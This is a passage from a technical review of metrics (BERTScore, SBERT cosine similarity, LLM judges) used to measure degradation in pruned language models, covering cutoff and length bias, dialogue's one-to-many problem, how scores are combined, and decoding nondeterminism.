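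The gap between BERTScore and ROUGE-L is too small to mean much. Each correlation averages six rankings, one for each country and language, and each ranking apparently contains five models. Swapping two neighboring models in a single ranking lowers the average by about 0.017, which is the size of the gap. The results for questions about photographs are more worrying, because BERTScore's correlation was sometimes negative, meaning it tended to give higher scores to models with fewer correct answers. However, even the strongest baseline got only 13% to 30% of the answers right, and rankings of weak models are unstable.

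The CUS-QA figures also concern whole models rather than single answers. A metric can rank models reasonably well while misjudging many answers, as long as its errors affect all the models about equally.

### Cutoffs and answer length

Researchers who need to judge whether answers are correct often choose a cutoff score and count every answer above it as right. This is common in work on uncertainty, which tests whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, had four people judge each of 450 model answers and compared their judgments with the results of seven automatic measures, including BERTScore and Sentence-BERT similarity.

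Most of the measures based on word overlap or embeddings agreed poorly with human judgments, partly because of their cutoffs. A bad cutoff can give nearly every answer the same label, and the best cutoff varied with the dataset and how wordy the answers were. Earlier papers had used 0.5 for ROUGE-L and 0.9 for Sentence-BERT, but neither will reliably work on another dataset.

Length can make the score too low for a correct answer and too high for a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer is "Thomas Edison" and a model gives it in a twelve-word sentence. Recall is close to 1, but precision may be only 0.6 because the other ten words have no good match. F1 is then about 2 × 0.6/1.6, or 0.75. A wrong two-word answer, such as "Thomas Newcomen", could easily score higher. Santilli and colleagues found that ROUGE-L's F1 favored short answers in this way and reported similar findings for other measures.

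The overlap and embedding measures marked long answers as wrong because they were long, and this bias was strong enough to distort the results. Counting the characters in an answer was a competitive way to predict its correctness when these measures decided which answers were correct, but it ranked last among the predictors when a language model judged the answers instead.

Santilli and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a comparison becomes biased when a measure's mistakes and the methods being compared depend on the same factor, such as length. Mistakes unrelated to the methods add noise without favoring any of them. The proof is about uncertainty methods, but the same concern applies to pruning. If selective pruning made answers longer or shorter and reverse pruning didn't, BERTScore would exaggerate the harm from selective pruning, and testing more prompts would not remove the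 bias.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) examined how often measures mark correct answers wrong separately from how often they mark wrong answers correct. They used 300 factual questions, four models from the Llama and Qwen families, and human verdicts on the answers. The cutoff mattered here too, and for one Llama model, ROUGE-L was among the good measures at 0.1 but middling at 0.3. Measures based on semantic similarity also did well at some cutoffs, so the case against them is weaker than Santilli and colleagues' results suggest.

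A measure can be unreliable even with a suitable cutoff. Ilia and Aziz summarized each measure's accuracy in a single number that combines both kinds of mistake. They found that measures with similar numbers could lead to quite different rankings of uncertainty methods, depending on which answers each measure misjudged. With poor measures, the method that was actually best often ranked only fourth to sixth out of seven.

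Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 61 used an automatic measure of correctness, but only 14 of the 61 compared that measure with human judgments.

Siam and colleagues avoided the cutoff problem by averaging the scores, but an average still depends on the scale. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) compared BERTScore with law students' ratings of simplified French insurance clauses. BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases and never came close to zero, even for unrelated sentences. The study used mostly English embeddings on French text, and the students often disagreed, so the exact figure won't apply elsewhere.

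### When the reference is the original model's answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing texts with references that people wrote or checked. A before-and-after test uses the original model's answer as the reference instead, which changes how often each failure occurs.

BERTScore should miss changed answers more often when it compares chat models' replies. The correct answers in the SQuAD sample that Risch and colleagues used average 23 characters, but a chat model often replies in a full sentence that repeats part of the question. The original and modified models will probably repeat the same part, and those words match almost perfectly whether or not the answer is right. A wrong name therefore has little effect on the score of a twenty-word reply, though it would noticeably lower the score of a two-word one.

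Differences in length should cause fewer false alarms here, because two versions of the same model tend to write answers of similar length unless the modification changes the model's style. F1 is symmetric, so if the original model answers in twelve words and the pruned model replies "Thomas Edison", the score is the same 0.75 as in the earlier example.

Together, the two failures can make BERTScore rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose one pruned model repeats the original's answers to 200 questions word for word, except that it puts a wrong name in 30 answers that were correct. Each of those 30 scores 0.95, like the Tesla sentence, so the model's average is 0.99. Another pruned model gets every answer right but rewords them all, and its average is 0.90. Rescaling with the illustrative baseline changes the averages to 0.98 and 0.75. The first model has lost 15 percentage points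 of accuracy and the second has lost none, yet BERTScore rates the first as much better preserved.

Real pruned models are unlikely to be this tidy, because heavy pruning also produces loops and nonsense. The translation tests suggest that BERTScore detects nonsense fairly well, so a large fall on SQuAD after 35% pruning is reasonable evidence that something went wrong. A small fall could come from a few lost facts, many harmless rewordings or both. Even if the score hardly falls, the model may still get many names wrong.

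The original model's answer also gives the metric only one reference to compare against. In the SQuAD data that Risch and colleagues used, each question has an average of 4.8 human answers, and a metric can reduce false alarms by taking the best match among them.

### Alternatives and their error rates

For SQuAD, the simplest alternative is to check whether the model's output contains a correct answer. Santilli and colleagues tested a strict version, in which every word of the correct answer must appear in the output in the right order. Its results matched people's judgments better than those of the other overlap measures and the embedding measures. Extra words don't count against an answer, so length causes fewer false alarms. But the test rejects correct answers that use synonyms, and a model can pass it by listing several guesses.

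Training a metric for the task helps with paraphrases. In the table, training raised BERTScore's correlation on SQuAD pairs without shared words from 0.27 to 0.52, and the cross-encoder reached 0.56. The cross-encoder also separated the printed examples much better, scoring "the NFL" 0.90 and "Luke" 0.01. But it gave "11" and "eleven" a similarity of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other.

Further training on specific weaknesses has had mixed results. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus trained a model on about 40,000 pairs of names and used it in BERTScore, which raised the rank correlation on NQ-open pairs with shared words from 0.45 to 0.51. Training a sentence-embedding model on numbers brought no improvement.

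A metric that compares only the two answers also ignores the question, which can determine whether they are equivalent. "1945" and "August 1945" are interchangeable if someone asks for the year but not if they ask for the month. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report that Bulian and colleagues trained a model in 2022 to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and that it performed better when it was also given the question.

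An entailment test can work without a reference answer. Risch and colleagues describe a method that turns an answer into a statement and checks whether it follows from the source passage, which would suit SQuAD. As in the unlearning studies, a strict entailment test can reject a correct answer that adds an unsupported detail.

Language models that judge answers agree best with people in most of these comparisons. In CUS-QA, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each model output was correct, given the question and the correct answer. Its verdicts on single answers correlated with human verdicts at 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the best overlap metric. On text and image questions together, it rejected about 12% of the answers that people accepted and accepted about 8% of those that people rejected.

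With those error rates, the judge can detect a collapse but may be too inaccurate for lightly modified models. It was wrong about 9% of the time overall. If its errors on the original's and the modified model's answers were independent, about 16% of questions would appear to flip even if nothing had changed. That is more than the largest share of flips Dutta and colleagues found after quantization. The true figure is probably lower because the judge tended to misjudge the same questions for every model, as Libovický and colleagues noticed, and an error on both answers doesn't create a false flip.

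A judge therefore needs checking against human verdicts on answers from both the original and the modified model. Ilia and Aziz found that 100 labeled answers per combination of model and dataset were enough to separate good judges from bad ones. The pruning study used twice that many SQuAD questions.

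## Whether sentence-embedding similarity notices a worse reply in dialogue

The other half of Siam and colleagues' score covers everyday conversation, which has no answer key. Most messages have many good replies, which can differ in meaning as well as wording. A modified model can therefore get a low SBERT cosine similarity for a different but equally good reply, or a high one for a less helpful reply that stays on topic.

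*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends deciding what to do in the evening. One suggests a movie, and the other says no, let's do something active. A model given the same suggestion replied, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are sensible, but they share no words and give opposite answers. Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

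Even with greedy decoding, pruning can change which of two nearly tied first words the model picks, and so lead to a different reply. The original model nearly gave that reply too, so it is probably no worse for the user, but the cosine similarity may fall a lot.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user writes, "I can't sleep and I have an exam tomorrow. Any advice?" The original model replies, "Put your phone away and get some rest. Don't stay up studying." Here are three possible replies from modified models, with invented cosines:

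| Reply | Cosine with the original's reply | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| "Put your phone away and get some sleep. Don't stay up studying." | 0.97 | Same |
| "Keep your phone on and don't rest. Stay up studying." | 0.86 | Much worse |
| "Write down what's worrying you, then read something dull until you feel drowsy." | 0.55 | About as good |

The bad advice scores far higher than the good alternative. The numbers are only illustrative, but they fit what Anschütz and colleagues found for this encoder, whose scores fell only slightly when a sentence was negated. Here, one good new suggestion lowers a model's average by 0.45, about as much as three reversals at 0.14 each.

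A reply can also get worse without contradicting anything. "Sleep and rest matter a lot before an exam, and so does studying" is on topic but gives no advice. Its vector would probably still be fairly close to the original reply's.

*Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) measures the similarity of a set of replies to one message by averaging BERTScore over every pair. Researchers could sample several replies from an unmodified model and average either BERTScore or sentence-embedding similarity in the same way to see how much its acceptable replies differ.

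### Studies of older dialogue systems

Liu and colleagues tested whether a reply's similarity to a real person's reply predicts how good people think it is. They took 20 casual conversations from Twitter and 20 technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies, of which one was picked at random, three came from dialogue systems and one was written by a person. Volunteers rated the 100 replies from each source on a scale of 1 to 5.

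The metric most similar to SBERT cosine similarity averaged one fixed vector per word in each reply and took the cosine of the two averages. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.23 on Twitter and −0.14 on Ubuntu, and the Ubuntu figure was not significantly different from zero. Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the weak result, because the ratings from two random groups of raters had a correlation of about 0.95. But with only 100 replies, the Twitter figure is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.40.

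In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user says they have never felt sadder and asks whether a friend really wants to hear the story. The real reply, which served as the reference, was that the friend had all day. All the embedding metrics gave a high score to the candidate reply "i'm just so happy for you", but people gave it a low one. Liu and colleagues suggest that these metrics measure topicality, meaning how closely a reply keeps to the reference's topic.

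The same metrics separated the dialogue systems with very small margins of error. On Ubuntu, one system averaged 0.650 and another 0.571, each ±0.003. An average can be this stable without measuring quality, and the same caution applies to an average over 200 conversation prompts in a pruning study.

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) used newer metrics and more careful ratings. Dialogue researchers rated replies to 60 conversations from each of two collections, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. In Topical-Chat, people discuss interesting facts, and in PersonaChat, each speaker plays a character. BERTScore's rank correlation with overall quality was 0.35 on Topical-Chat and 0.15 on PersonaChat. For Skip-Thought, an early neural network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, the correlations were 0.12 and −0.05.

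They also had people write a second reply to each message. On Topical-Chat, these new replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 for quality, while the original human replies, which served as the references, averaged 4.25. A metric based on closeness to the reference gives a reply a lower score for departing from it, even when the departure is an improvement. The new writers may have had an advantage, since they were writing single replies for people to rate, while the original speakers were having a conversation.

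*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics on ten datasets, six of which had human references. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings of single replies. An asterisk marks values that were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | BERTScore | Deep AM-FM | METEOR | DEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
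| PersonaChat | 0.12* | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| DailyDialog | 0.10* | 0.02* | 0.01* | 0.36 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.03* | 0.06* | 0.06* | 0.40 |
| Twitter customer service and chat (DSTC6) | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Deep AM-FM is the closest of these to SBERT cosine similarity, since it compares BERT embeddings of the two replies, though it also adds a measure of fluency. DEB doesn't use the reference and scores whether a reply fits the conversation so far. The first two rows reuse Mehri and Eskenazi's ratings, so they don't independently confirm the earlier results.

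The three metrics that use a reference were close to useless on DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, which cover daily life and people's feelings and are probably the closest to everyday conversation. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word-overlap metrics did better on some other datasets because weaker systems wrote the replies, and irrelevant words are easy to detect. That explanation would fit the evidence from compressed models, where distance tracks harm best when the harm is large. But it doesn't account for BERTScore doing better on ConvAI2 than on PersonaChat, since stronger systems wrote the ConvAI2 replies.

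Averaging scores over many replies can help show which source of replies is worse. On Topical-Chat, BERTScore ranked five sources almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.9. But on DailyDialog, which had only two systems to compare, BERTScore gave the worse one a higher score.

### Current models and newer encoders

These dialogue systems are all far weaker than current chat models, and none of the studies tested Sentence-BERT. More recent results are similar. *DRE* (2025) reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 between embedding-based metrics and human ratings on three dialogue datasets. Most metrics that used a large language model as judge had correlations above 0.6.

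Sentence encoders may not even measure similarity well on this kind of text. In *SEFORA* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of comments on student essays. BERTScore and encoders based on MiniLM and MPNet, the network underlying all-mpnet-base-v2, all correlated with those ratings at below 0.3. A larger encoder from OpenAI reached 0.67, but only when the researchers added a sentence before each comment explaining what the comment was. These comments are short pieces of advice, like many of a chat model's replies, although they aren't chat.

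The choice of encoder mattered less in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compared 500 pairs of model responses. The three recent encoders it used gave largely the same pattern of correlations with other similarity measures. The paper objects to embedding similarity because a single score doesn't show which properties make two responses alike. A low score could come from a change of advice, tone or format.

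### The case for sentence embeddings

The best evidence in favor comes from *SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), which used the same encoder as Siam and colleagues. Its test set had 252 instructions, ranging from blog post suggestions to coding and logic problems, each with a response written by an expert. For each of 12 models, Aynetdinov and Akbik averaged the cosine similarity between the model's responses and the expert responses, then compared these averages with human grades. Other researchers had already graded eight of the models. Aynetdinov and Akbik graded the other four, and one person did most of that grading.

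| Metric | Correlation with human grades | Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT cosine similarity | 0.970 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.944 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.933 | 7 |

The cosine's correlation of 0.970 is high. It exceeds a GPT-4 judge's 0.863, although the judge's figure leaves out GPT-4's own responses. But ROUGE-L, which only counts shared words, scored nearly as high as the cosine. The models ranged from plain GPT-3 and LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, to GPT-4, so even a crude metric could rank most of them correctly. Two of the cosine's four errors came from ranking GPT-3.5 Turbo below two older models that people considered worse.

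The study compared averages for whole models, so it doesn't show how well cosine similarity judges a single response. Siam and colleagues also report averages, so that limit matters less for their study. The larger difference is in the references. Aynetdinov and Akbik say a person should write the target response, or at least check it. A response that departs from an expert's is more likely to be worse than one that departs from a math model's unchecked small talk.

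Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used a model's own replies as the reference in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it writes, which changes its behavior without changing its weights. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to be dismissive toward distressed users, then tried to steer it back to compassion at each layer in turn. The steered replies were most similar to the model's normal, compassionate replies around layer 29, where a language-model judge also rated the results best. In a similar test of honesty, similarity peaked around layers 23–26 and the judge's scores peaked around layer 26.

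Similarity to a model's own output can therefore track quality in dialogue, but the conditions here were favorable. The researchers knew that the reference behavior was the good one, and the difference was large. The judge gave the normal replies 81 out of 100 for compassion and the dismissive ones 25. A lightly pruned model is unlikely to change as much or in such a clear direction.

Cosine similarity also agreed with a judge in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which measured how close a model's text was to a concept the researchers wanted it to express. This tests topic, which sentence embeddings should be good at detecting.

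Adding known bad answers as a second reference can help. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) compares a response with a set of correct answers and a set of wrong ones to find which set contains the closest match. The method agreed with human annotators 96% of the time on question answering. Nobody has such a list of wrong replies for ordinary conversation, although researchers could write some for a fixed set of prompts.

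### Long and broken replies

By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 reads only the first 384 word pieces of a text. If the two models' replies match up to that point, their cosine similarity is exactly 1, even if the modified model then gives a dangerous instruction. Few replies to small talk are that long, but pruned models often get stuck repeating text, which can easily fill the rest of the limit.

What happens to the score then depends on where the loop starts and what it repeats. Suppose a modified model gives the original's reply word for word and then loops. Write $k$ for the length of the good reply in word pieces, $\mathbf{g}$ for the average vector of its tokens, and $\mathbf{r}$ for the average vector of the loop's tokens. The encoder averages over everything it reads, so the vector for the whole output is roughly

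$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{k}{384}\,\mathbf{g} + \left(1-\frac{k}{384}\right)\mathbf{r}$$

The original's vector is $\mathbf{g}$. The next table gives the cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ if both average vectors have length 1. It assumes a cosine between $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ of 0.3 when the loop repeats a meaningless symbol and 0.8 when it repeats a phrase from the reply.

| Length of the good reply | Loop of symbols | Loop of a phrase from the reply |
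|---|---|---|
| 60 word pieces | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 384 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reader would see the same fault in every case, a good reply followed by endless repetition, but the score ranges from 0.45 to 1.00. Real scores will differ because a token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so the repetition would also change the vectors of the good part. The general pattern should still hold, with the same fault able to produce a low score after a short reply and a near-perfect score after a long one.

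Comparing replies sentence by sentence avoids the length limit. To evaluate honesty, Herbster and colleagues matched each sentence in one reply with the most similar sentence in the other, much as BERTScore matches tokens. This covers the whole reply but, like BERTScore, doesn't penalize repetition.

They therefore counted repetition separately, as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. In ten-turn conversations, the simplest steering method raised this share within a reply from about 4% to 18%. At high strengths, it also lengthened single replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so an encoder with a 384-piece limit would cut off more than half of a typical reply.

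### Grading replies directly

Steering researchers often ask a language model to grade each reply instead of relying on its similarity to another reply. Herbster and colleagues had a judge model score honesty and coherence (fluency, structure and grammar) separately, each out of 100. Telling Llama to hide its mistakes lowered its honesty score from 93 to 24 but its coherence score only from 95 to 94. A single similarity score can't show whether a model has started to lie fluently or has lost the ability to write.

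Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also graded relevance, meaning whether a reply addresses the user's message. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, such as personality traits and impersonations of famous people, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies. The steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were told how to behave. They averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for those two models. The averages cover all trials, so they may include steering stronger than anyone would use in practice.

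The steered models still expressed personality traits very well, averaging 90.8 against 87.9 for the same Llama model when prompted instead. Bas and Novak found that steered models often abandoned the user's request for the steered behavior. A relevance grade can detect this without a reference because the judge reads the user's message.

Direct grades can miss damage too. One of Herbster and colleagues' methods restored Llama's honesty grade to 77 and kept its coherence grade at 87, but the model's accuracy on MMLU test questions fell from 82.2% to 65.8%. Grades also depend on the judge's instructions. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that judges did worse with the prompts given to human raters than with prompts written for judges.

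For dialogue, the most direct replacement for similarity is to show a judge both replies and ask which is better. Herbster and colleagues did this with the AlpacaEval instruction set, comparing the steered model's responses with those of the same model without steering. A win rate below 50% for the steered model means steering made the responses worse. The test uses the same pairs of outputs as a similarity score, but doesn't penalize the modified model for giving a different reply that is just as good.

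## Whether the two scores can be averaged and read on one scale

Averaging two scores makes sense if a change of 0.1 means about the same thing in each. That is doubtful for the combined score of Siam and colleagues, because they rescaled BERTScore but not the SBERT cosine. A rescaled BERTScore of 0 is the average for random pairs of sentences. A cosine of 0 means only that the two vectors are at right angles, and two unrelated replies to small talk may well score higher. So a cosine of 0.5 may be a much worse result than a rescaled BERTScore of 0.5.

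### Equal weights, unequal influence

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) shows how far apart two such scales can be. For the same answers, cosine similarity was above 0.99 for every model, while BERTScore F1 averaged 0.833 to 0.848. The cosines suggest near-perfect agreement, but if the BERTScores are raw and come from the same RoBERTa-large network, they are barely above the score for two unrelated English sentences. Sentence-BERT's training should spread cosines out more than the plain RoBERTa vectors used here, so the mismatch in the pruning study is probably smaller.

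Rescaling also changes how much influence BERTScore has. It multiplies every rise or fall by 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the score for unrelated pairs. With an illustrative *b* of 0.83, the factor is about 5.9. Suppose pruning lowers the raw BERTScore on question answering from 0.95 to 0.90 and leaves dialogue unchanged:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, raw | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
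| BERTScore, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| SBERT cosine on dialogue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average using raw BERTScore | 0.875 | 0.850 | −0.025 |
| Average using rescaled BERTScore | 0.753 | 0.606 | −0.147 |

The answers are the same in both cases, but the change looks trivial by one average and serious by the other. Standard BERT has a different baseline from RoBERTa, so the factor in the pruning study may not be 5.9. If *b* were 0.6, it would be 2.5.

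Rescaling BERTScore doesn't change the order of models by BERTScore, but it can change their order by the average of the two scores. Suppose one pruned model has a raw BERTScore of 0.95 and a dialogue cosine of 0.70, and another has 0.90 and 0.80. The second model has the higher average with raw BERTScore (0.850 to 0.825), but the first has the higher average after rescaling (0.703 to 0.606).

This gives readers less reason to trust the order of the three pruning schemes. Selective pruning would be last under any positive weights if it had the lowest score on both tasks, but if it was last on only one, its place in the average would depend on the choice of scale. Siam and colleagues discuss only the combined score, so readers can't tell which is true.

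Each score's influence on the average also depends on how much it varies between models. If BERTScore has a standard deviation of 0.15 across the pruned models, the cosine score has one of 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated, BERTScore accounts for 90% of the variance in the average, which is then mostly a question-answering score.

### What the average hides

A model that scores 0.9 on question answering and 0.5 on dialogue has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 0.7 on both. The first may have kept nearly all its reading comprehension and lost much of its conversation, while the second changed moderately on each. The harmonic mean separates them:

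$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.643 \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 + 0.7} = 0.7$$

Some unlearning researchers use the harmonic mean for this reason, and BERTScore uses it to combine precision and recall, which share a scale because they come from the same table of token similarities. Here the harmonic mean would pull the result toward the lower score, but which score is lower can depend on whether BERTScore is rescaled. With a raw BERTScore of 0.90 for question answering and a cosine of 0.80 for dialogue, dialogue is the weaker task. Rescaling turns the 0.90 into 0.41, which makes question answering the weaker one. A rescaled BERTScore can also be negative, which makes the harmonic mean meaningless. Printing the two scores side by side avoids these problems and takes little extra space.

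### Separating the metric from the task

The two scores are hard to compare even side by side, because each metric is used for only one task. If question answering scores 0.45 on rescaled BERTScore and dialogue scores 0.82 on cosine similarity, pruning may have changed the answers more than the dialogue, or rescaled BERTScore may give lower numbers than cosine similarity.

Scoring both tasks with both metrics would separate the two explanations. The models have already produced the outputs, so the only cost is running two small encoders on 400 more pairs of texts per pruned model's comparison. Here are two invented results, both with the same 0.45 and 0.82:

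| | Question answering | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Case 1: SBERT cosine | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Case 2: BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Case 2: SBERT cosine | 0.48 | 0.82 |

In case 1, switching metrics on the same answers changes the score by about 0.33, while switching tasks under the same metric changes it by about 0.05, so nearly all of the gap comes from the metric. In case 2, the gap comes from the task. In real results, the metrics could also agree on one task and not on the other. That might happen if the pruned model's conversation fell into loops, which the two metrics handle differently.

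### A composite with a contradiction term

Neither of the two metrics is good at detecting reversed meaning, so averaging them doesn't fix that. A composite can include a separate measure of contradiction. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, built one for a study of prompts. They made small edits to 50 programming problems, such as changing "max" to "min", and checked whether language models still wrote code for the original problem. To measure how far an edit had moved the prompt's meaning, they defined

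$$\Delta = 0.40\,D_{\text{sentence}} + 0.60\,(1 - \text{BERTScore}) + 0.40\,P_{\text{contradiction}} + 0.70\,D_{\text{span}}$$

$D_{\text{sentence}}$ is a distance between sentence vectors, and $D_{\text{span}}$ is the average cosine gap between stretches of equal length. $P_{\text{contradiction}}$ comes from a RoBERTa model trained to detect contradictions between texts. The formula compares two prompts rather than two outputs, so it doesn't measure degradation, but a similar contradiction term could help measure it. If a pruned model credits Tesla instead of Edison with inventing the phonograph, a contradiction model has a good chance of detecting the error. Ismailov and Asanova's term also covers neutral pairs, where neither text implies or contradicts the other, so it might penalize a harmless extra detail if applied to outputs.

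The paper gives no reason for the weights, which add up to 2.1 even though it describes the result as an index from 0 (identical) to 1 (disjoint). The weights also don't show how much each term matters. If the BERTScore is raw and rarely falls below 0.83, its term can add only about 0.10, whereas the contradiction term, with a smaller weight, can add 0.40. On prompts with one pivotal word swapped, Δ and a plain SBERT distance had opposite associations with whether the code would still pass the original tests.

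Weighting the two scores equally also needs a justification, which Siam and colleagues don't give. One could collect answers from many modified models, have people judge which answers got worse, fit the weights to those judgments for some of the models, and test them on the rest.

### How much an unmodified model's answers vary

A similarity score of 0.80 between the pruned and original models means little without knowing how similar the original model's answers are to each other. If two of its answers to the same prompt typically score 0.80, the pruned model's answers differ from the original's no more than the original's differ among themselves. If they typically score 0.99, the pruned model's answers have changed. Siam and colleagues don't report this same-model similarity.

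With random sampling, the similarity between a model's answers to the same question can be well below 1. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, at the default temperature of 1.0. They compared the answers with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder from the pruning study, and rescaled the cosines from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. Average similarity on this scale was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash, which correspond to ordinary cosines of about 0.86 and 0.94. GPT-5's lowest-scoring question had an ordinary cosine of about 0.74. Answers averaged 1,586 tokens for GPT-5 and 827 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the encoder's default length limit would have truncated many of them.

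Replies in conversation seem to vary more. Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, took 61 messages from chats in which two people solved science problems together, and had four OpenAI models reply to each message 100 times. Replies from the same model had an average cosine of 0.715 to 0.795, while replies from different models averaged 0.443 to 0.604. Hao used a different encoder, from OpenAI, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the bird flu ones, but they show that replies from an unchanged model can have a cosine of 0.75 in dialogue. When Hao also gave a model the earlier chat messages, the median similarity between its replies and the ones it wrote without them was only about 0.40 to 0.45.

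Researchers can measure same-model similarity with BERTScore too. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) does this by generating ten clinical notes from the same transcript and scoring every pair.

However, the same-model and original-to-modified scores have to be averaged in the same way. Dalla Pria and colleagues also reworded each question in five ways, and GPT-5 appeared more consistent across the rewordings (0.962) than across repeats of the same question (0.932). This is probably because they averaged the vectors of 30 answers to each rewording before comparing them, which smooths out differences between single answers. If the original-to-modified score compares single answers, the same-model score should too.

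With this ceiling and a floor from unrelated answers, both halves of the combined score can go on a more comparable scale:

$$\text{position} = \frac{S - F}{C - F}$$

Each score can be rescaled as $(S - F)/(C - F)$, where $S$ is the similarity between the original's and the modified model's outputs, the ceiling $C$ is the same-model similarity, and the floor $F$ is the similarity between answers to different prompts. Suppose question answering has a floor of 0.15, a ceiling of 0.95 and a score of 0.71, while dialogue has 0.25, 0.75 and 0.60. Both rescaled scores are 0.70, so both models are 70% of the way from unrelated to unchanged. This is baseline rescaling with the ceiling in place of 1. It still doesn't make a drop of 0.1 equally harmful on both tasks, and the rescaled score becomes unstable if the floor and ceiling are close together.

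### When greedy decoding gives different text

With greedy decoding, which Siam and colleagues used, same-model similarity is exactly 1 if a second run of the original model produces identical text. Kübler and colleagues found in their reruns that the text can differ, because rounding errors depend on the order of additions.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change a computer's result. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Many programs for graphics processors (GPUs) change the order of additions with the batch size, the number of prompts processed together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Slides from UNC Charlotte summarize the company's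 experiment, in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. With programs that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Three other studies measured how often this happens. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) ran a small Qwen3 model on arithmetic and science questions and compared the first 128 tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the 16-bit number formats bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware.

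| Study | Model | What varied | Prompts with different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Kumar R | Qwen3-0.6B | Nothing | 0 of 60 |
| Khan and Kumar R | Qwen3-0.6B | Four prompts at a time instead of one | 104 of 150 |
| Yuan, Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Hardware and batch size, bfloat16 | Over 90% |
| Yuan, Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Hardware and batch size, 32-bit | 2.2% |
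| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Number format | 82% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Number format | 100% |

The models in the last row are general-purpose relatives of the ones Siam and colleagues pruned. The effect of batch size can also be irregular. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a single prompt, a batch of 8 changed the answer from token 58 onward, but batches of 32 and 128 didn't change it.

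A tiny rounding error can change the rest of an answer when two tokens are nearly tied for most probable. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have". Each later token depends on all the earlier ones, so the two runs were then continuing different texts, and nothing in greedy decoding makes them converge again.

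Khan and Kumar R found that the first difference always came at a near-tie. With batches of four, the median first difference was at token 44, early enough to change most of a typical reply. Du and colleagues found that 24 of 59 pairs of diverging answers from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama ended at different lengths. The lengths differed by 34 tokens on average and by 236 at most.

The damage to capability is often much smaller than the change in text. On a programming test, Du and colleagues' two versions of Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text for only 26.2% of problems, but both passed or both failed on 97.6%. Correctness changed more often in math, where 19% of the same model's answers to grade-school problems switched between right and wrong.

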